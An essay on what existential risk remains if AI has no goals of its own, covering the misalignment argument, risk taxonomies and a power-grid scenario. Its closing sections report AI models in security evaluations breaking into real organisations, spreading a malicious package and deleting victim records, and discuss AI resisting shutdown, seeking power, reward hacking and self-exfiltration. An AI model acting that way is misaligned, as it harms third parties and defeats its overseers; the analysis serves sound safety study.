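# What risk remains if transformative AI has no goals of its own: accident, misuse and structural risk

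## The misalignment argument and what changes when AI is human-directed

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems lead to human extinction or otherwise permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the worry about machines taking over to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might come to rule the world, and to the computer scientist Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. Over the past two decades, philosophers and AI researchers have developed this worry into what is often called the misalignment argument: capable AI will probably have goals its makers did not intend, will seek power to reach them, and may disempower or kill humanity in the process.

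An AI system could be very powerful and have no aims except the ones people give it. Suppose that AI changed society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that every system still carried out human purposes. The central claim of the misalignment argument would then be false, but the danger could remain, because several steps of the argument don't depend on where an AI system's aims come from.

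### The argument in five premises

Writers divide the argument up differently. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises and puts a probability on each. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gets it down to three before looking for holes in it. Vold and Harris use four, and these lead only to the conclusion that people could build such a system, which is a good deal weaker than saying that they probably will. A version in five premises keeps most of the substance:

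1. Capable AI systems will be goal-directed: they will make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives.
2. Their goals will differ from the ones people meant them to have.
3. Most goals, whatever they are, give a system reasons to gain and keep power.
4. Some systems will be able to take that power from humans.
5. Humans will not get it back, so the loss will be permanent.

The case for expecting goal-directed systems is mainly economic. Running a business, a laboratory or a military campaign means choosing actions for their likely outcomes, and Carlsmith argues that systems that can't do this will be of limited use. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (research, strategy, persuasion), plan in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could do with more power over people.

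Part of the reason to expect an AI to have the wrong goals is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a system could be brilliant at planning and have goals that include nothing people care about.

The thesis only establishes a possibility, so the argument needs a further reason to think that real systems will be misaligned. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini find one in reinforcement learning. In this training method, a system attempts a task and a reward signal adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, learned to steer in circles and collect points instead of winning the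 race. Even when the reward is right, a system may learn the wrong lesson from it. Another system learned to pick up shields in a game with monsters, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

The misalignment argument links goals to power through the thesis of instrumental convergence, which goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and to Bostrom. Certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with a very wide range of final goals. Even a system that aims only to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers.

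The most relevant objection to these two theses comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Bales and colleagues discuss. He argues that what matters is the goals future systems will actually have, and that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will constrain those goals. If he is right, we can learn rather little from facts about goals in general. Human-directed AI is the extreme case of such constraint.

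Bales and colleagues suggest that AI systems might get power through superior ability, sheer numbers (software is easy to copy) or voluntary transfer, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Some statements of the argument also rely on a sudden jump in capability, which Carlsmith does not treat as essential. He argues that the loss might be permanent because power-seeking systems would work against people trying to fix the problem, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. In April 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

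Grace's most damaging point is that "goal-directed" may mean different things in premises 1 and 3. A utility maximiser, meaning a system that always takes the action that scores best on one fixed measure of outcomes, would often have a use for every resource within reach. A thermostat is also goal-directed in a thin sense, and between the two lies a wide range of systems that push towards some result without seeking every possible means to it. Demand may well settle somewhere in that range, because a buyer who can't state exactly what she wants has good reason to avoid a system that will pursue her stated goal without limit. The goal-directedness that businesses would pay for may therefore not be the kind that produces a drive for power.

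### Defining powerful AI by its effects

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was setting priorities for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change in society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition does not depend on whether the AI has aims of its own, so it can be used to ask what happens if enormously powerful AI has none.

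He also gave a more detailed version, which a technology satisfies by meeting any one of three conditions:

- AI systems could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of total wages.
- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

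None of these conditions mentions goals. Karnofsky said explicitly that the definitions leave open many comparisons with human minds, and that a system could qualify without consciousness, emotions or many human abilities. One of his examples is software that greatly reduces the labour of interpreting surveillance data. Such software plainly wouldn't need goals of its own, though he thought whether it counted as transformative would depend on how things played out. In a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he added that the idea of a globally catastrophic accident makes sense only for certain kinds of AI, and that transformative AI includes other kinds too.

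Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define a narrower class, prepotent AI. Deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try. This definition also concerns effects. A "system" can be any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not anyone would call it an agent. Critch and Krueger prefer not to rely on Bostrom's reasons for thinking a superintelligence unstoppable, because those seem to assume something close to rational agency. Without such agency, a virus can kill a far more intelligent host by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

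Prepotence is an awkward fit for human-directed AI in one respect. If every system obeyed its operator, and all the operators agreed to stop, they could order their systems to stop. Human-directed AI would therefore be prepotent only if its effects continued despite that order, as an engineered pathogen would keep spreading after everyone involved regretted its release. This problem doesn't arise for transformative AI, since people might be able to halt the transformation but fail to do so.

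### Goals, independent goals and unsupervised action

When people talk about AI "having goals", they often conflate three things: having goals at all, having goals that no person supplied, and acting without anyone watching.

Suppose a retail company puts an AI system in charge of its logistics. The board instructs it to deliver every order within two days and keep freight costs below last year's. Nobody checks on it for a week. The system forecasts demand, moves stock between warehouses and books space on ships. When a port closes, it finds another route and hires the lorries it needs.

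This system has goals, at least in the sense needed to predict its behaviour. It uses a model of the world to choose actions that lead to punctual, cheap deliveries. It also acts without supervision. But it lacks independent goals, which are aims that a system pursues across situations and that no person gave it or would endorse. If the board drops the two-day promise, the system stops planning around it. Carlsmith allows for this in a footnote, noting that something can plan like an agent once it has a task and still have no ongoing objectives when it has none.

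Two variations on the example show that having goals of its own and running without supervision are separate properties of a system. A program that converts sales figures into purchase orders by fixed rules makes no plans, so it has no goals in the relevant sense, yet it may run for months without supervision. Another system might send every shipment to a manager for approval but use the options it lists to steer her towards a larger fleet that nobody asked for. That system would have an independent goal despite close supervision. Whether a system runs unattended or needs human approval for each decision is therefore poor evidence of whether it has goals of its own.

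The goals also don't have to sit in any single component. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with separate models. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another splits the chosen plan into tasks. No single model aims to raise earnings, but the combined system plans for that because somebody designed it to. Grace describes a similar arrangement across a whole economy, in which some systems make films, others direct traffic, and one behaves like a person whose job is to make Walmart profitable. That system makes strategic plans and forecasts the market, but shows no interest in reorganising the universe for Walmart's benefit.

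Human-directed AI is AI whose aims in each task come from the people or organisations that operate it. The definition applies regardless of how long the system runs alone, how much damage it could do or whether the operator's aims are decent.

### Which premises fall

Stipulating that humans direct the AI removes premise 2, the one about unintended goals, but the AI can still make mistakes. Carlsmith describes a system that trades shares to make money and loses it because it misjudged a price. Its designers did not intend that behaviour, but the system had the right objective, so he does not count the behaviour as misaligned. Misaligned behaviour in his sense is both unintended and competent, like an employee stealing from the company, whereas the bad trade is more like an employee giving a poor presentation.

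Premise 1 still holds in a modest form, since the logistics system does plan towards the aims it is given. The premise about reasons to seek power is harder to assess. Assigned goals generate such reasons just as independent ones do. For example, a company that owns the port can more easily offer two-day delivery. But if the system acted on such a reason and then resisted the board's attempts to restrain it, it would no longer be human-directed, because nobody gave it the aim of resisting and the board wouldn't endorse it. Premise 3 therefore holds only for power that the operator wants or will tolerate, though some operators will want a great deal. As Bales and colleagues remark, people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals, in which case the worry about power-seeking doesn't rely on instrumental convergence.

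The two remaining premises change when humans direct the AI. The question of whether an AI system could take power from humans becomes whether some humans could use AI to take it from the rest, or whether most people could lose it without anyone trying to take it. Permanence then depends on whether those who lost power could ever regain it. Neither question depends on AI having goals of its own.

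Carlsmith gives the best argument that little existential risk remains if AI doesn't seek power. Such a system can do only as much harm as its present power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people try to stop it. He therefore sees much less reason to expect that people would fail to notice or stop a problem before it threatened humanity as a whole. This seems about right for malfunctions. It is much less reassuring when a government is using the system and doesn't want to correct anything, or when rival companies each have reason not to be the first to switch theirs off. In those cases people would be the ones resisting correction, and obedient AI would help them resist.

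The first question is what risk remains, and through what chain of events, if AI only ever does what people direct it to do. The second is whether someone who now bases the case for concern on that remaining risk has widened the original argument or conceded it. Carlsmith said in 2021 that his argument was not the only version of the worry, and that AI could cause existential catastrophe in other ways. His argument may still have been the main support for the case for concern.

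*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) supplies the usual terms for the remaining risk. Accident risk comes from AI systems that behave in ways their developers and operators did not intend. Misuse risk comes from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Structural risk comes from the incentives and surroundings that shape AI or that AI shapes, even when nobody is malicious and every system works as intended.

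## How a risk is sorted into accident, misuse or structure

"Accident" and "misuse" both describe the last step before a harm, such as a self-driving car misreading the road or a fraudster sending out faked audio of somebody's boss. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the causal chain is often much longer, and that people who look only at the end of it will consider too few remedies. Such people will try to make systems more robust and easier to interpret, or they will restrict access to the technology and punish culprits, but these measures may not change whatever made the last step likely.

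Taking a structural perspective means looking at those earlier steps. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of Europe's railways in 1914. Railway schedules interlocked, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise their armies, and had to mobilise completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen the First World War, even though many of the decisions behind the war were defensive. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but any contribution they made was neither an accident nor misuse, since the trains ran as designed and nobody used them illicitly.

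### The counterfactual test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking whose behaviour would have to change for the risk to fall. For misuse, it is most obviously the malicious person, who might have had other motives or no access to the technology. For an accident, it is an engineer, who might have been more patient, competent or cautious. In both cases, a change in one agent could make the harm much less likely. The structural perspective is meant for the many situations where the level of risk would stay about the same whichever single agent behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

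Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose ten developers are building powerful AI, each independently has a 20 per cent chance of releasing an unsafe system, and a single release is enough to cause the harm. The chance that at least one developer fails is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If one developer becomes perfectly careful, the chance that at least one of the other nine fails is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 per cent. If there were only one developer, the same improvement would cut the risk from 20 per cent to zero. A rule that halved every developer's chance of failure, to 10 per cent, would reduce the total risk to about 65 per cent.

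However, this calculation doesn't account for incentives. The test would give the same result if the ten developers were careless for unrelated reasons and weren't competing at all. So the test identifies situations in which many people can each cause the harm, which isn't quite what "structural" suggests.

Incentives matter when each developer's 20 per cent chance of failure depends on what the others do. Suppose the careful developer takes longer to release its system, and its rivals hurry to win its customers, which raises each rival's chance of failure to 25 per cent. The total rises to 92 per cent, which is higher than before anyone became careful. If the rivals relax instead, and their chance of failure drops to 15 per cent each, the total falls to 77 per cent. One developer's caution can therefore lower or raise the total, and we would need to know a lot about the market to predict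 which.

The result also depends on which agent we imagine changing. Suppose all ten developers had copied the same flawed training method, so that they would either all fail or all succeed. The total risk would be 20 per cent, and it would stay there if one of them switched to a better method. But the person who published the method could remove the risk by publishing a correction that the developers adopted. A risk is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense only if no single agent, whether a developer or anyone else, could make much difference to it.

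### How AI and its surroundings affect each other

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the clearest case in 2019 was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to analyse surveillance data, one state might be able to locate its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. The rival would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost those weapons. AI would have made such a war more likely even if no AI weapons were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that nobody yet knows how plausible this is.

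They see a similar danger in cyber operations. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into one another's networks in advance. They also mention that AI might have less dramatic effects, such as producing monopolies by favouring large companies, replacing workers, or eroding privacy by making personal data cheap to collect and sell. None of these effects requires a malfunction or a malicious user, although a malicious user could make some of them worse.

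People's surroundings also shape the AI systems they build. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a straightforward technical accident. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to have prevented the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

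The counterfactual test gives two different results here. If the engineers had left the brake on, the pedestrian would probably have lived, so their decision made nearly all the difference to this crash. But a different team under the same pressure might well have switched the brake off too, in which case replacing the engineers would have done little to prevent crashes of this kind. Before applying the test, we have to decide whether we are asking about a single event or a type of event, and whether someone else would have made the same decision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't work this out in detail, but they do say that more and better engineers might have helped Uber, and that career and market pressures had also raised the risk.

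The distinction matters because it points to different remedies. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can use regulation and legal liability to change the incentives for every company at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and expertise. The problem is harder between countries because no legitimate authority stands above them all. Their example is Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Someone in his position can know that a weapon is prone to accidents and still feel unable to do without it. Even so, rival states have sometimes reached agreements, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer.

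### Structure as a perspective or a category

If market pressure helped to cause the Uber crash, it is hard to say whether the crash belongs under "accident" or "structure". Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that we don't have to choose, because structure is primarily a perspective that people can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. The crash had structural causes and also involved some incompetence. Similarly, research incentives can contribute to misuse, since researchers who want recognition may publish a language model that other people use for mass misinformation.

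On this view, the question of what share of existential risk is structural may have no answer. Suppose a company cuts its security budget to keep up with competitors, and a terrorist steals its model and uses it to attack a city. (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described a similar chain of events in a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks.) The attack required both the terrorist and the competition, because without competition the company would have kept its security and the theft would have failed. Removing either cause would remove all of the risk, so measured this way, misuse and structure would each account for 100 per cent of it.

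The same difficulty arises when a human's aims and an AI's both contribute to a harm. The research group AI Impacts describes a deal in which a man called Bob gets a great business, an AI with misaligned values gets the future, and the rest of the world loses. Bob had to be willing to misuse the technology, and the AI had to be misaligned, so neither set of values explains the outcome alone. An AI with no goals of its own couldn't be a party to this deal, but Bob would still be willing to misuse the technology.

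Clarke and Whittlestone propose two questions that do have answers: how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures. They don't rule out a category of structural risks, in which structural causes are especially important, but they warn that its boundaries would be vague. Clarke later said that the whole abstraction now seemed to him mostly unnecessary. Things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and he couldn't say what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" one of them.

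Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, instead adds detail to the framework. He divides the causes that precede a harm into structural causes and causes in the system, and makes harmful feedback loops a third category. Like Clarke and Whittlestone, he thinks that accidents and misuse depend on the wider social and technical setting. His categories may help to simulate how a harm develops, but they can't be used to divide up the total risk either, because a single disaster could easily involve all three.

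I think Clarke's later view is too pessimistic for one purpose.

To find out whether human-directed AI could still cause a catastrophe, we can limit structural risk to cases where nobody is malicious, every system does what its operator wants, and incentives alone cause the harm. Some cases will still be borderline, but an accident won't count as structural just because someone involved had a competitor.

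### Krueger's attack on accident and misuse

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), David Krueger asked people to stop dividing existential risk ("x-risk") from AI into accident and misuse. Krueger, who had written with Critch on prepotent AI, thinks the large majority of this risk is structural, and he compares it to climate change. He expects companies to release AI systems recklessly and ignore the harm to everyone else, because he thinks this happens by default with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. He says hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit.

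Neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes this behaviour well. To Krueger, "accident" suggests an effect that nobody could have predicted, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests someone who set out to do harm. He later clarified that he objected less to the words than to treating every risk as one or the other.

Many of the replies were about the choice of words. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", not "accident", sounded like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but answered that if people avoid talking about structure, they will think developers just need to be more careful and will miss the incentives that push them to be less careful.

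Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. But a commenter, Olivier Coutu, reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. People evidently understand the word differently, but this has little bearing on AI.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought "accident" sounded minor, like breaking a plate, but he was more worried about the proposed replacements. Another commenter had suggested "recklessness". Bensinger objected that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for somebody else, and that the discussion would drift from the properties of the AI to the psychology of its developers.

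The more important disagreement is about intentions. Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. He finds that newcomers who hear about AI killing everyone tend to assume that somebody wanted it to, and to keep assuming it however often he corrects them. Bensinger also found the distinction natural. He would class the case of a would-be dictator who fails to align his AI as an accident, because the dictator's plans for the system don't matter if he can't get it to carry them out.

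Krueger asked what "intend" meant here. Did the developers have to seek the outcome, or was it enough that they could predict it? He had already come across a legal scale that makes finer distinctions, and Krueger recommended it in a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post:

- Intent: the person seeks the outcome, which corresponds roughly to misuse.
- Oblique intent: the person knows that the outcome will be a side effect.
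- Recklessness: the person knows that it might be a side effect.
- Negligence: the person should have known that it might be.
- Accident: nobody could have expected the person to know.

Krueger found it hard to believe that Uber's engineers didn't realise that disabling the brake would probably make their cars less safe. If he is right, they were at least reckless, and "accident" understates their responsibility. In the example of the ten developers, those who know about their 20 per cent chance of failure and go ahead anyway are reckless, while those who never check are negligent. The overall risk is 89 per cent in both cases. The scale therefore helps in deciding whom to blame or punish, but it doesn't show how many other people would have done the same thing or whether the unsafe system had goals of its own.

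### Two obedient systems at war

Although Byrnes defended the line between intended and unintended behaviour, he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse are a bad dichotomy for existential risk. He gave the example of a war between two countries that each have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Each side's generals want their AGI to help them win, even if that means killing people in the other country and innocent bystanders, and the two AGIs together kill everyone. Byrnes doesn't call this an accident, because neither AGI has done anything its designers didn't want. It may not be misuse either, because he wouldn't necessarily call either side bad actors.

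Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended human extinction, and suggested that intentions are best seen as incomplete specifications. That seems right about the outcome, since the generals intended each attack but not the combined result. But Byrnes can still say that each system followed its orders at every step. Whether AI has independent goals depends on how each system behaves, and on that reading the example does describe an existential catastrophe in which every AI is human-directed.

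The two-country war is an odd case for the counterfactual test, because a surrender by either side might save most of humanity. The situation is structural because each government expects to lose if it is the one to change. The ten developers were in almost the opposite position. In the original calculation, any one of them could become careful without losing anything, but it would hardly have mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call both kinds of problem "structural", but persuading one participant is nearly useless when there are many, while in the two-country war it could work very well if somebody could make it safe for that participant to agree.

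Byrnes's example shows that such a catastrophe is possible but gives no reason to think it likely. The generals presumably want their own population to survive, and a capable, obedient AI could warn them that the plan would kill everyone. The catastrophe would therefore happen only if they misjudged the danger, lacked time to heed the warning, or chose to risk extinction rather than accept defeat. Byrnes regards such cases as less central than an AI that seeks power and kills everyone against its designers' wishes.

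Krueger could be right about the "large majority" of existential risk, and about the importance of incentives, even if most of the danger depends on misalignment. He says explicitly that structural risk is not a synonym for risk without out-of-control AI. If a race led a careless company to release a system with goals of its own, he would count the result as structural. Setting aside the doubts about shares, suppose that four-fifths of existential risk had mainly structural causes, and that three-quarters of this portion depended on somebody releasing such a system. Three-fifths of the total would then depend on AI with its own goals, and only one-fifth would be structural risk that could remain with AI under human direction.

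### Where later schemes put independent goals

Classifications of AI risk have multiplied since 2019. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, describes a repository of 777 risks collected from 43 taxonomies.

 

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* explains that the repository sorts risks partly by cause. It labels each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk comes before or after deployment. MIT FutureTech more recently counted at least 74 frameworks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

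These labels separate two kinds of unintended behaviour that "accident" groups together. An AI might misjudge a share price or deliberately work against its developers, but only the second causes harm on purpose. Several later schemes make a similar distinction. Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 overview divides catastrophic risk into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It puts accidents caused by a poor safety culture under organisational risks, and AIs that pursue undesirable goals of their own under rogue AIs. Competitive pressure has its own category, AI races.

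Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's version. The Shah who replied to Krueger is the first author, and Dafoe is among the others. They distinguish four areas:

- Misuse: a user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that it doesn't know needs maintenance.
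- Structural risks: harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk closely resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test, with AI systems added to the list of things one might change. They separate misalignment from mistakes by what the AI knows, and they use "know" very broadly. An AI counts as misaligned if it has learned an instinctive bias, or if training has led it to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good. Their misalignment class therefore covers more than AIs with independent goals. They also say that the areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, because they chose them to group risks that call for similar countermeasures. For example, a misaligned AI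 that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of a company's computers would fall under both misuse and misalignment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses only three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary reliability problems. The 2025 edition used the same three classes and, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), put bias under malfunctions as well. Systemic risks also differ from structural risks. The 2026 edition divides them into labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy, so Byrnes's war between obedient systems has no obvious place there.

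*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), by contrast, has a taxonomy of safety research with a separate class for AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. The paper calls this class "lack of control enforcement", a confusing name because a company can also fail to enforce controls on a system that has no goals of its own.

| Scheme | Main classes | Where harm from independent goals goes |
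|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, misuse, structure | Accident, possibly with structural causes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI races, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Rogue AIs |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misalignment |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunctions, under loss of control |
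| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | Lack of control enforcement, adversarial attacks and others | Lack of control enforcement |

These differences make it easy to misread what somebody is worried about. If humans directed all AI, the class of rogue AIs would be empty, and DeepMind's misalignment class would lose most of its risks. The corresponding classes in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme and in the international report would shrink but still contain some risks. A researcher who worries about AI accidents or malfunctions may be thinking of a power cut or an AI takeover. The number of classes left wouldn't measure the remaining risk either, because it depends on how finely each scheme divides risks.

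DeepMind's definitions also leave a gap that matters for human-directed AI. Shah and colleagues define misuse as use against the developer's intent. Suppose a government builds its own AI system and uses it to crush the opposition. The system does what its developer intended, so under their definitions this is not misuse, misalignment or a mistake. It may not be structural either, if a change of heart by the ruler would have prevented it. The gap is understandable in a company's plan for making its own products safe, and it doesn't claim to cover everything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse more broadly, as unethical use, which includes this case.

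If AI has no goals of its own, the remaining accident risk is roughly what DeepMind calls mistakes. Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that significantly affects humanity. Standard safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI, although they admit that the record partly reflects their high threshold for severe harm. Their argument depends on developers using the safeguards they have, which Uber's engineers failed to do when they switched off the emergency brake in its car.

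## Accidents without independent goals

Google DeepMind bases its case for worrying less about mistakes on the record of ordinary safety engineering. How well that record applies to AI depends on which accidents can still happen when systems have no goals of their own and how easily people can catch them.

### Which accidents remain

An AI system directed by humans doesn't cause the accidents that the misalignment argument predicts. It doesn't lie to its operators to protect its own plan, resist shutdown, or collect money and computers for purposes nobody gave it. It can still write false reports, because it may have learned to write reports that look good to whoever scores them, but these don't serve a hidden plan.

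The retail company's logistics system, which plans for fast delivery and low freight costs, could still go wrong. A manager tells it to clear a warehouse before an inspection, and it sells off the stock when she only wanted tidy aisles. The board forgets to mention drivers' rest hours, so the cheapest plan ignores them. A war closes a port for a year, and the system, which has only dealt with strikes and storms, keeps planning for a reopening next week. Competitors' systems respond by booking the same alternative port, which becomes congested. The manager has ten thousand bookings a day to approve and can't check them, so she approves them all.

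These are, in order, a misread instruction, a badly specified task, an error in unfamiliar conditions, a failure that spreads between connected systems, and an operator's trust in output she can't check. One accident can easily involve several of them.

Badly specified tasks are the hardest to classify. A system that ignores drivers' rest hours is competently doing something its owners didn't intend, which is how Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour. One way to tell whether it has an independent goal is to correct the instruction. If the owners add rest hours to the task and the system respects them, the fault lay in the instruction. If the system instead looks for ways to keep tired drivers on the road and disguise their hours, it has an independent goal.

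### A power grid that runs short of reserves

Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of scheduling a region's power stations, and the managers tell it to cut yearly running costs by 8 per cent without causing blackouts. Some of that money pays for reserve, which is generating capacity kept ready in case a power station or a line fails. The engineers used to hold 2,000 megawatts in reserve. The largest station produces 1,200, so the system calculates that 1,300 would cover the loss of any single station. It lowers the reserve to 1,300 and meets its target. The managers could have prevented everything that follows by making the old reserve a fixed limit that the system couldn't lower to save money.

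The smaller reserve may not be enough if two stations fail on the same night. Say there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a double failure that needs more than 1,300 megawatts of reserve. The chance that ten years of records contain no such failure is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the system has probably learned from data in which the extra reserve was never necessary. The developer would probably find nothing wrong by testing the system on the same records. The developer could have tested it on invented, harsher winters as well, and a regulator could have required this.

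The engineers in the control room watch the reserve fall over the next few months. They could overrule the system, but costs are down and there have been no blackouts. To object, they would need their own estimate of the risk of a double failure, but the company stopped producing one when it bought the system.

Then extreme cold shuts down the largest station and another of 700 megawatts. The old reserve would just have covered the loss, but the new one is 600 megawatts short. Automatic switches cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. If they cut off too few, other stations disconnect to protect their equipment and the blackout spreads. The region next door can't help, because its operator uses the same software and has also lowered its reserve. Each operator was relying on imports from the other, which they could have discovered by comparing their plans. That night, the engineers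 have perhaps a few minutes to black out some districts deliberately.

People may die of cold before repair crews restore the power. The system had no aim beyond the one its managers gave it, and someone could have intervened at every stage, though the time to do so shrank from months to minutes. The accident therefore fits DeepMind's view that known safeguards can prevent such harm, but it also resembles the Uber crash in that the people who could have kept a safeguard had a reason to remove it.

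### The breaches Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a real case in which an assigned task and a faulty set-up together caused harm. Anthropic reports that it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found six runs in which versions of its model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

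In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic uses such exercises to measure how dangerous a model could be as an attacker, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent misuse. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that had built the exercises.

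The harm differed among the three models. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

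Anthropic acknowledged that both companies had missed chances to prevent this. They could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran or reviewed the records more thoroughly. Clear instructions about which systems were off limits would probably also have helped. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the testers missed them too because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity even when everything goes to plan, and because the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

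In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The models had been told to attack a network and that nothing they could reach was real. The company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Where a model recognised a real system and carried on, Anthropic's explanation was that the model thought the system was part of the exercise. If Anthropic is right, the breaches were accidents within an assigned task, in which a false statement in the instructions led to harm.

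### Anthropic's second reading

Six weeks later the company partly withdrew that interpretation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth breach, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records belonging to its victim. Anthropic now thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It identified two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to do harm to finish a task).

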